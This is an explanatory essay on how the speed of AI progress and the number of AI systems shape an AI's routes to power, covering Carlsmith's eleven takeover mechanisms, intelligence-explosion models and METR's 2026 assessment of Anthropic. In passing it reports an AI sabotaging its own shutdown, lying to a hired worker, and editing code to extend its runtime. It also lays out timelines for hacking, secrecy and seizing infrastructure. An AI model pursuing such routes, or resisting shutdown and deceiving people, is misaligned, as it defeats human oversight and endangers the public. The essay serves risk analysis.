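# How the speed of AI progress and the number of advanced systems shape AI routes to power

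## What routes to power are at issue, and what do speed and number mean?

An AI takeover is a lasting state in which AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens, and people cannot reverse it. Researchers who study this possibility mostly worry about a system that gathers money, computers, allies or weapons in ways its developers did not intend. Gathering any of these is a route to power, a way the system could gain more influence over events.

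Which routes to power could work depends partly on the AI system and partly on the world around it. The speed at which AI capabilities grow matters a good deal because it determines how long everyone else has to notice trouble and respond. The number of advanced systems also matters a good deal, since a system far ahead of the rest probably faces weaker opposition than one with many equals. "Speed" and "number" each have several meanings, and it is easy to argue from one meaning to a conclusion about another.

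Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the vocabulary. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at some work that brings power (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and model the world accurately enough to represent what power over people would bring. Carlsmith put the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. He called the first figure subjective and highly unstable, and it is best read as a statement of how worried he was.

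### Why a system with other goals might seek power

In this report, power-seeking means gaining or keeping influence, resources or freedom of action because they help with many goals, and doing so in ways the developers did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes it from ordinary malfunction with the example of an electrical grid. The designers want a control system to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. This may do serious harm, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying its one town, or if it resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

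An AI system may seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Money buys things, extra computers run more calculations, and a system that is switched off achieves nothing. A planner able to recognise these facts therefore has some reason to acquire money and computers and to avoid being switched off, whatever its final goal. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. OpenAI produced a small demonstration when it trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders nonetheless learned to barricade their room with movable blocks, the seekers learned to fetch a ramp and climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the game got going. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning was involved and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

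An agent can find power useful without pursuing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Even an agent that does pursue power usually wants only a modest amount. The argument for takeover depends on the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this. He grants that AI systems develop goals nobody intended. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore chests. But the known examples are mild, and many involve very simple systems.

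Thorstad is less convincing when he uses a chatbot's answer as evidence. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it said no, giving sensible moral reasons. But a system that did plan to do this would have good reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes elsewhere in the paper that a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to say so.

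There is also a little evidence from how models behave, which is better evidence than their answers. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model tried to sabotage its own shutdown, sometimes even after explicit instructions to allow it. The overview calls such incidents relatively minor and says the support they provide is far from definitive, which seems right. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith also conceded that he had earlier left instrumental convergence too vague. He now argues that some incentive to seek power is not enough, and that one has to weigh the whole choice, as one would for an employee tempted to hack the company's payment system: how likely the theft is to succeed, what she would have to do along the way, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with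 her salary.

Whether AI systems would seek power is disputed. The question of routes is how a system could gain power if it did seek it.

### Eleven mechanisms

Carlsmith's answer builds on a list in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to control the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for a reading group, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Carlsmith doesn't require this, and several of his eleven entries are resources or circumstances, such as having computers or not being watched, rather than skills. He means the entries as illustrations and expects that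 any real case would involve things nobody has thought of.

He begins with capability enhancement, in which a system gets better at what it does or acquires new skills. A system that is excellent at AI research but clumsy with people might use its research skill to give itself social skills. Besides cleverness, improvement can require computing power, data, and trial and error, some of which can only happen at the pace of the physical world. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still fall well short of the best organisations with the best tools.

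Secrecy matters because people who notice an attempt to gain power can try to stop it. A system might hide its role by acting through a shell company or posing as a human customer. But some activities, such as running a factory, are hard to hide.

Hacking can give an AI system access to other people's money, information, computers and machines. Carlsmith's example of a really difficult clean-up is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The threat depends on how well a system's attacks work against the defences of its time, which will also have improved.

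Computing power, or compute, lets a system run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. A system could rent servers as any business does. 80,000 Hours describes a small real case in which an AI system for scientific research tried to extend its running time by editing the code that limited it. Manufacturing chips is far slower, as a single plant costs billions of dollars.

A system could get money by investing, by selling goods and services, by theft, or by gaining a hold over someone rich. The first step might be very small. Carlsmith imagines a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, but the laboratory notices and shuts it down. How much money a system gets depends heavily on where it starts and whom it competes against.

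Automated infrastructure covers factories, laboratories, vehicles, drones, weapons and power grids that run with little human work. An intruder who controls the software in a warehouse run by robots controls the warehouse, whereas human workers might question the intruder's orders. General-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing would matter most, because a system that controlled them could use them to build other things.

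An AI system might get people to do work that machines cannot by paying them, making them promises, persuading them or threatening them. According to 80,000 Hours, this happened on a small scale in early 2023, when an AI system that could not solve a CAPTCHA (a picture puzzle that websites use to block bots) hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the system replied that it had a vision impairment, and he did the job.

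Social influence is broader than command over particular workers. A system might lobby against a law requiring closer monitoring of AI, or steer public argument in its favour. Carlsmith compares this to Russia's intervention in the 2016 American election. A system might also back a politician, company or dictator who suits its purposes.

Technology development means inventing what is not yet available, such as faster chips or a new weapon. An AI system may face the same delays here as everyone else, because some kinds of science need laboratories, staff and physical experiments, which take time however good the ideas are.

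AI systems could coordinate better than human groups. Copies of one system working at a bank, a power company and a ministry, for example, might share what each has learned and act at the same moment, without the misunderstandings common in human conspiracies. Carlsmith can also imagine systems with fairly different objectives working together against people.

The last route is destructive capacity, through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, armed drones, or attacks on food or water. A credible threat may be enough. This capacity does not always require unusual ability. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, remarks that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI system would also be immune to disease and might have no location to retaliate against.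 People also have advantages, since most of the world's infrastructure is built for human use.

These mechanisms can reinforce one another. A system could use stolen money to rent computers, run more copies of itself on them, and have the copies earn more money. The sequence doesn't have to involve crime or violence, since a system could gain a great deal of power by selling people things they want. A system that seeks power by some of these means may also be unwilling to use others. For example, developers might train out the tendency to harm people directly but leave the tendency to hoard money.

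Whether an attempt would succeed depends on the opposition as well as on the system. Carlsmith expects the opposition to be stronger than it was when he wrote, with better ways to detect and contain misbehaviour, some of them using other AI systems. Sotala makes the same point about biological weapons: how much skill in attack counts as dangerous depends on how good the world's defences are. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, questions a more basic assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom likens a supercomputer's relation to people to a man's relation to a mouse, but Davis suggests it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Carlsmith's list helps somewhat here because it divides "power" into parts, and we can ask whether more intelligence would help with each. It plainly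 would help with hacking, but it would help less with building a chip plant.

### Five senses of takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from one level of frontier AI capability (the frontier being whatever the best systems can do at the time) to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith distinguishes five things that people mean when they predict a dramatic takeoff:

- A fast takeoff takes little time. Days to months is the usual range, against years or longer for a slow one.
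- A discontinuous takeoff goes much faster than earlier trends would have led one to expect.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor, or one AI system, with far stronger AI capabilities than anyone else.
- An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that improve AI make progress accelerate sharply.
- Recursive self-improvement is narrower. One particular system improves itself, uses the improved abilities to improve itself again, and so on.

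People often conflate a fast takeoff with a discontinuous or concentrated one, or with an intelligence explosion or self-improvement, but a takeoff can be fast without any of these. Suppose some measure of capability has doubled every month for five years, and the dangerous level is eight times the present one. Capability would reach that level in three doublings, or three months, which is fast. The growth is also continuous, and anyone could have predicted it by extending the trend. If five companies advance together, the takeoff is not concentrated. If the growth comes entirely from people buying more chips, there is no intelligence explosion and no self-improvement.

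A takeoff can also be discontinuous but slow. If the measure had been doubling every ten years, the same eightfold rise should take thirty years. If it took five years instead, the takeoff would be discontinuous but still slow. A company that outspends its rivals for a decade could bring about a concentrated takeoff without any sudden jump.

Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. If a system improves itself by 10 percent in the first round, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third, and so on, with each gain half the previous one, it can keep improving forever but will never be more than about 21 percent above its starting point. If each round instead brought another 10 percent and took less time than the last, growth would keep accelerating and produce an explosion. Which of these happens is an empirical question about AI research. Thousands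 of systems in many laboratories could also produce an explosion without any of them improving itself, if each sped up the design of the next generation.

Bostrom described another way AI progress could be fast, which he called a hardware overhang. Computers may become cheap and plentiful before anyone knows how to write the software for advanced AI. When the software arrives, a great deal of hardware is already available to run it, so capability jumps without any feedback loop.

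Carlsmith thinks serious risk can arise without any of the five, but that they matter for other reasons. For example, a fast takeoff leaves less time to learn from warning shots, which are visible cases of power-seeking that people can still contain.

### Four senses of number

Advanced AI systems can be counted in at least four ways, by running copies, distinct models, developers or distinct sets of goals. A model here is the trained program, and a copy is one running instance of it. If three developers each have two models, and each model has a million running copies, there are six models and six million copies. The number of distinct sets of goals could be anything from one to six million, and it cannot be worked out from the other counts.

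A million copies of a single model count as one system if they all aim at the same state of the world, because each copy's goal is then met whichever copy brings that state about. 80,000 Hours describes such a case, in which a developer runs hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level system as workers, and every copy shares a power-seeking goal that the original had concealed. But if each copy's goal refers to itself, such as keeping its own instance running or collecting its own reward, the copies are rivals despite their identical training and could count as many systems. Different instructions from different users might also make their aims diverge. Two companies may train quite different models that end up with compatible aims, and two models from one company may work against each other.

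The number of copies affects how much work a system can do, and the number of developers affects who could switch it off or regulate it. The number of models matters for flaws, because a weakness in one copy of a model is probably shared by all its copies. Who opposes whom depends on how many distinct sets of goals there are and whether their holders can make and keep agreements.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already allowed for a unified world order made up of many agents. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A superintelligent machine could be one, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Like a liberal state, a singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own ends. It could also form without conquest if all sufficiently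 advanced individuals came to hold fundamentally the same values, because Bostrom would count them together as one agency.

The world as a whole is unipolar if one system or actor holds decisive power, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. A unipolar world may still contain many running copies of AI systems, and the one actor in charge may be human. People can end up without power in either kind of world. Carlsmith gives the example of chimpanzees, who have no control over the world even though no single human rules it. He also holds that the eleven mechanisms matter in much the same way in both kinds of world.

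### Decisive and major strategic advantage

A concentrated takeoff gives somebody a lead, but not necessarily control. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other means large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. What counts as such a lead depends on the period. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer suffice. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy, because the winner may also need to be safe from every later attack.

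Sotala thought this set the bar too high for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a system could destroy civilisation and itself without ever dominating the world. He therefore defined a major strategic advantage as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophic risk is one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. By that definition, the large nuclear powers have had a major strategic advantage for decades without conquering the world.

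The lower threshold changes which routes deserve attention, because a system does not have to be superintelligent, or even good at most things, to have a major advantage. It might need only one of what Sotala calls "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. A failed attempt could also make a later one easier if it left institutions in disarray and governments unable to plan together.

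The size of the advantage also matters to the argument about motives. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith observes that much of the classic literature assumes a system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. For such a system, the risk of failure matters little, and if it has qualms about one path, it can probably find another. Even a slight preference for having the world might then be enough to motivate a takeover. If victory would not be easy, the system has something to lose, and Thorstad's question applies again in full. Carlsmith notes, however, that a large set of AI systems would face much the same incentives if each could easily escape human control, even if none could take over the world alone.

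## How fast are AI capabilities growing, and could growth speed up sharply?

AI capabilities are growing quickly by the usual measures, and growth at Anthropic, a leading developer, has probably sped up a good deal since late 2025. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. If better AI improves the research that produces the next AI systems, growth could keep speeding up until it becomes an intelligence explosion.

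Such a loop could run through hardware or software. AI systems could help design faster chips, but chip factories take years to build. With software, which here means the algorithms, data, code and training methods, a company can put an improved system to work on its successor almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on an explosion driven by software alone. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

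### A simple model of the loop

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed number of computers. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same computers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up if the amount of research the AI systems can do grows faster than the amount each new improvement requires.

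Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that growth in the AI research workforce could outpace the rising difficulty of finding software improvements. They wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that has since developed the model further. The main quantity is r, the returns to research effort. The software level S is proportional to C^r, where C is the total research effort to date, so if r is 1.5, S doubles one and a half times whenever C doubles. AI systems supply new effort at a rate proportional to S.

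To double S, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has also doubled by then, so the new doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last one. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer. If the first doubling takes four months, the lengths in months are as follows:

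| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Third | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Seventh | 1.0 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| Tenth | 0.5 | 4.0 | 58.0 |
| All ten together | 17.5 | 40 | 214 |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. With AI systems improving AI systems, the company would get there in under a year and a half if r = 1.5, but would need almost eighteen years if r = 0.7.

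Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds a one-off jump in speed when AI systems become able to automate the research. After that, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Taken literally, the model with r = 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings in less than twenty months. This is impossible because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits, and r must fall below 1 before it does. Nobody knows how many doublings are possible before then.

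### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares research effort with software gains in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and values above 1 would mean acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are wide. Two of the three extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

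The data are also poor, as Ho and Whitfill emphasise. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help much more on big computers than on small ones. An estimate may therefore attribute to researchers progress that depended on more hardware, in which case r would be lower once the hardware stopped growing. Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

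Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to calculate how fast an explosion might be. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. About 17 months after full automation, which has not happened yet, research would be running more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

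This calculation also needs a second parameter, how much adding researchers speeds up progress, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. The averaged data imply that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6. This is surprisingly high, since extra researchers often duplicate each other's work, as the same paper points out. If doubling the researchers only doubled the rate, as in the simple model above, the same r of about 1.4 would give a tenfold speed-up after roughly 23 months. That would still be extremely fast, but changing this one doubtful parameter changes the estimate a lot.

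### What could hold the loop back

The simple model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that a frontier developer could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. They divided the ten trillion tokens (small pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate each day by the number a model uses for a day's research work. But the AI researchers' experiments would have to share the computers that run the researchers themselves.

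Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large useful experiments have to be, which is still unknown. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve the problem, because they would also make the largest training runs more efficient. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

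Work that AI cannot do is another obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which let a company get more research from the same computers on tasks AI already performs, from capability gains, which add new tasks to those AI can perform. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work on a project and people do the rest. Even if the AI part took no time, the project would go only ten times faster. Efficiency gains alone can therefore speed up research only so much, and for growth to continue, AI has to take over the tasks people still do. Nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

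Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. In programming and mathematics, companies reduce their need for such text by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research may suit this method too, since a system can change some code and measure the result. Biology is harder because it needs slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

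Finally, a large training run can take three months or more, but in the table above, with r = 1.5, software is doubling every month by the seventh doubling. To match that pace, companies would have to keep improving an existing model or find ways to train new ones much faster. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the effect of such delays between rounds of research.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, which is a reasonable but fairly weak claim. The evidence on diminishing returns leans towards acceleration, and there is too little evidence on the other obstacles to say much either way. Chan and colleagues ask governments to get more information from the companies, find ways to steer or restrain automated research, and prepare for its effects.

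### The measured pace

The best-known measure of pace is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three months. This raised yearly growth from about threefold to about tenfold, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace partly to companies using a rising share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and that share cannot rise forever.

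Time horizons no longer work well for the strongest models. METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and the suite has too few long tasks. In May 2026, when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update of 20 November on publicly available models, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

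Even a perfect measure of an AI's time horizon would not show how much AI speeds up research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* makes this point about another of METR's measures, which compares the cost of AI agents with that of people. What a system can do alone is a poor guide to how much it helps a researcher. Measuring that help would require having the same researchers work with and without AI, which is hard to organise.

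The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This avoids relying on one set of tasks, but a point on the index has no obvious practical meaning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to past data on four measures of progress and checked which curves best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the growth rate once without setting off a feedback loop. Epoch's later figures are fairly consistent with such a one-time increase, as the best score on the index rose by a steady 14 points or so a year between September 2024 and September 2026.

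A total can also start growing faster even if each of its parts keeps growing at the same rate. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, had come to account for more of it.

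### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Published figures also leave out unreleased models. METR got access to some of these for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

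METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would make about two years of its earlier progress in one year, but this does not mean its models would be twice as capable.

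Estimates of the speedup depend a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives speedup factors of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, but only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make some of the acceleration an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

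According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 percent, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and its fully autonomous contributions are still smaller. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and writing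 code or running analyses twelve times faster does not make a whole company twelve times faster.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, a serious weakness that METR states at the top of the report. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check how well the redacted evidence supports them. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

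Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The argument about rivals has some force, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

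### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic had given more cautious figures before METR's report. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR read both versions and said that the public one understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

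These figures conflict less than they appear to. The 1.7 for Haiku and METR's 1.9 both measure growth in benchmark scores, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's August statement is about how much AI speeds up research. Benchmark growth can rise for other reasons, such as a better training method that people devised. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. So METR could be right about a doubling in October even if Anthropic was right that AI had not doubled the speed of its research in August.

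The difference matters because Anthropic treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

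### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The pace of AI progress could double without leading to an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. AI assistants might make researchers twice as productive and then provide little further gain, leaving progress at the higher speed. Anthropic's computing power was also growing during the period that METR studied, even if that growth did not accelerate. An explosion driven by software alone would have to continue without growth in computing power.

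In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which METR introduced in July, the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI can keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Drawing on this analysis, Chan and colleagues say that the productivity gains from AI had not reached this point but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Both papers came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

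The amount of work that AI does can overstate how much it speeds up AI progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must then have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That condition is very uncertain, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because experiments may still have to wait for computers.

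After METR's report, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so at least one well-informed forecast was too low. But the extrapolation assumes that whatever doubled the pace will keep working as AI takes over the harder parts of research. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

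Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, computers for experiments and computers for running AI systems that do research. This information would allow much better estimates of r.

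## How does the speed of growth change which routes can succeed?

Every route to power has a build time, which is the time from starting the route until it yields power. Breaking into a badly protected server might take an afternoon, while building a chip plant takes years. In the meantime, banks and governments improve their defences, rival developers release new models, and the company that made the power-seeking system trains its successor. The faster AI capabilities grow, the more the opposition will have changed before a slow route yields power.

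This suggests that fast growth favours quick routes. But more capable systems might also make the slow routes quicker, and researchers disagree about how much they could speed up work in the physical world.

### The arithmetic of build time

Suppose capability on some measure doubles every T months, and a route takes D months to build. By the time it is built, the newest AI systems will be 2^(D/T) times as capable as the newest ones were at the start. If capability doubles every 4 months, the newest systems will be about 23 times as capable (2^4.5) by the end of an 18-month route, but only about 4 percent more capable by the end of a one-week route. If capability doubled once a year, it would grow less than threefold over the 18 months.

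The formula also gives a deadline. If a plan can succeed only against systems at most four times as capable as those at its start, it has to finish within two doublings of capability. That means two years if capability doubles every year, eight months if it doubles every four months, and two months if it doubles every month.

These figures are only illustrations. A four-month doubling time is close to recent measurements but may not hold for 18 months. In the simple feedback model of AI research, if the first doubling takes four months, software improves about ninefold in 18 months with r = 0.7 and more than a thousandfold with r = 1.5. It is also unclear what "23 times as capable" would mean in a contest. A model with a time horizon 23 times as long can do much longer tasks, but it may not be 23 times better at noticing a hidden bank account.

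The calculation assumes that the power-seeking system does not improve and that its opponents are fully up to date, and neither assumption is quite right. The system might get hold of better models or recruit its own successor, and most defenders run old software. Suppose a bank installs AI defences a year after they come out. If capability doubles every year, those defences are half as capable as the newest systems, but if it doubles every four months, they are only an eighth as capable. Fast growth therefore hurts a system that needs a long time to gain power and helps one that can use a new ability at once. It also turns a fixed lead in months into a bigger advantage over rivals.

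Longer routes also give people more time to discover the plan. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent a month, a plan has about a 40 percent chance of staying hidden for 18 months and about a 5 percent chance for five years.

The time a route takes also affects which AI systems would have a motive to try it. Carlsmith's (2024) *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that a takeover attempt makes sense from an AI system's own point of view only if the system plans and sticks to its plans, cares about outcomes in the world, and cares about them far enough into the future to gain power and then use it. Taking over the world doesn't help someone who wants coffee in five minutes if the takeover takes longer than that. A five-year route could therefore tempt only systems with goals that reach beyond five years, while a route of a few days could tempt many more. Carlsmith expects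 most takeover plans to need a fair amount of patience, and he considers the assumption that AI systems will have it a weak point in the classic arguments.

### Which routes are quick?

Nobody has measured how long an AI system would need for each of the eleven mechanisms in Carlsmith's 2021 report, so most of the times in this table are guesses. The quickest routes come first.

| Route | Using what already exists | Building something new |
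|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Hours or days | Weeks or months to find new flaws in a hard target |
| Compute | Hours or days to rent or seize servers | Years for a chip plant |
| Coordination | Hours or days among copies of one model | Months to reach agreements with other models |
| Secrecy | Days to set up a front | As long as the route it hides |
| Capability enhancement | Days for better tools | Three months or more for a large training run |
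| Money | Days for a theft | Months or years for a business |
| Human labour | Hours for one errand | Months for a loyal organisation |
| Destructive capacity | Hours or days with control of existing weapons | Months or years for new weapons |
| Automated infrastructure | Days, where software controls it | Years for factories and robots |
| Technology development | Weeks for software | Months to decades for physical inventions |
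| Social influence | Weeks for a campaign | Years for lasting political positions |

The best-supported time estimates are for physical work. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) draws on his work at the drug company Pfizer to give rough durations for drug development. Making a candidate molecule takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and observing long-term effects can take decades. The estimates for chip plants and large training runs are also based on experience.

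There is less evidence about the faster routes. The Taskrabbit case suggests that a single errand can be quick, but it is weak evidence about recruiting hundreds of people and keeping them loyal. Attacks on software can run at computer speed, which allows many attempts in a day. Estimates of how long a well-defended target would hold out, or how long it would take to win political influence, are guesses.

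The two columns often differ more than the rows do. Robots, factories and weapons are slow to build but may be quick to seize. So how long a route takes depends a good deal on what people have already built and connected to a network.

### What fast and slow growth favour

Fast growth favours digital routes because an AI can complete them before anyone updates the defences. It also favours routes that rely on surprise. If a model can suddenly find a kind of software flaw that no earlier model could, companies will not yet have looked for such flaws. A new technology gives its owner a similar advantage until others learn to defend against it, and they have less time to learn if the next one arrives a month later.

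On the other hand, fast growth leaves fewer routes to power, and in Carlsmith's framework this makes it harder for a system that is averse to one plan to switch to another. If a system can succeed only by hacking data centres and lying to their operators, an aversion to hacking and lying leaves it with no acceptable plan. Carlsmith thinks even fairly crude training against such conduct might be enough to deter a system in some cases. This depends on the training producing a real aversion, since a system that had only learned to hide its lies would not be deterred.

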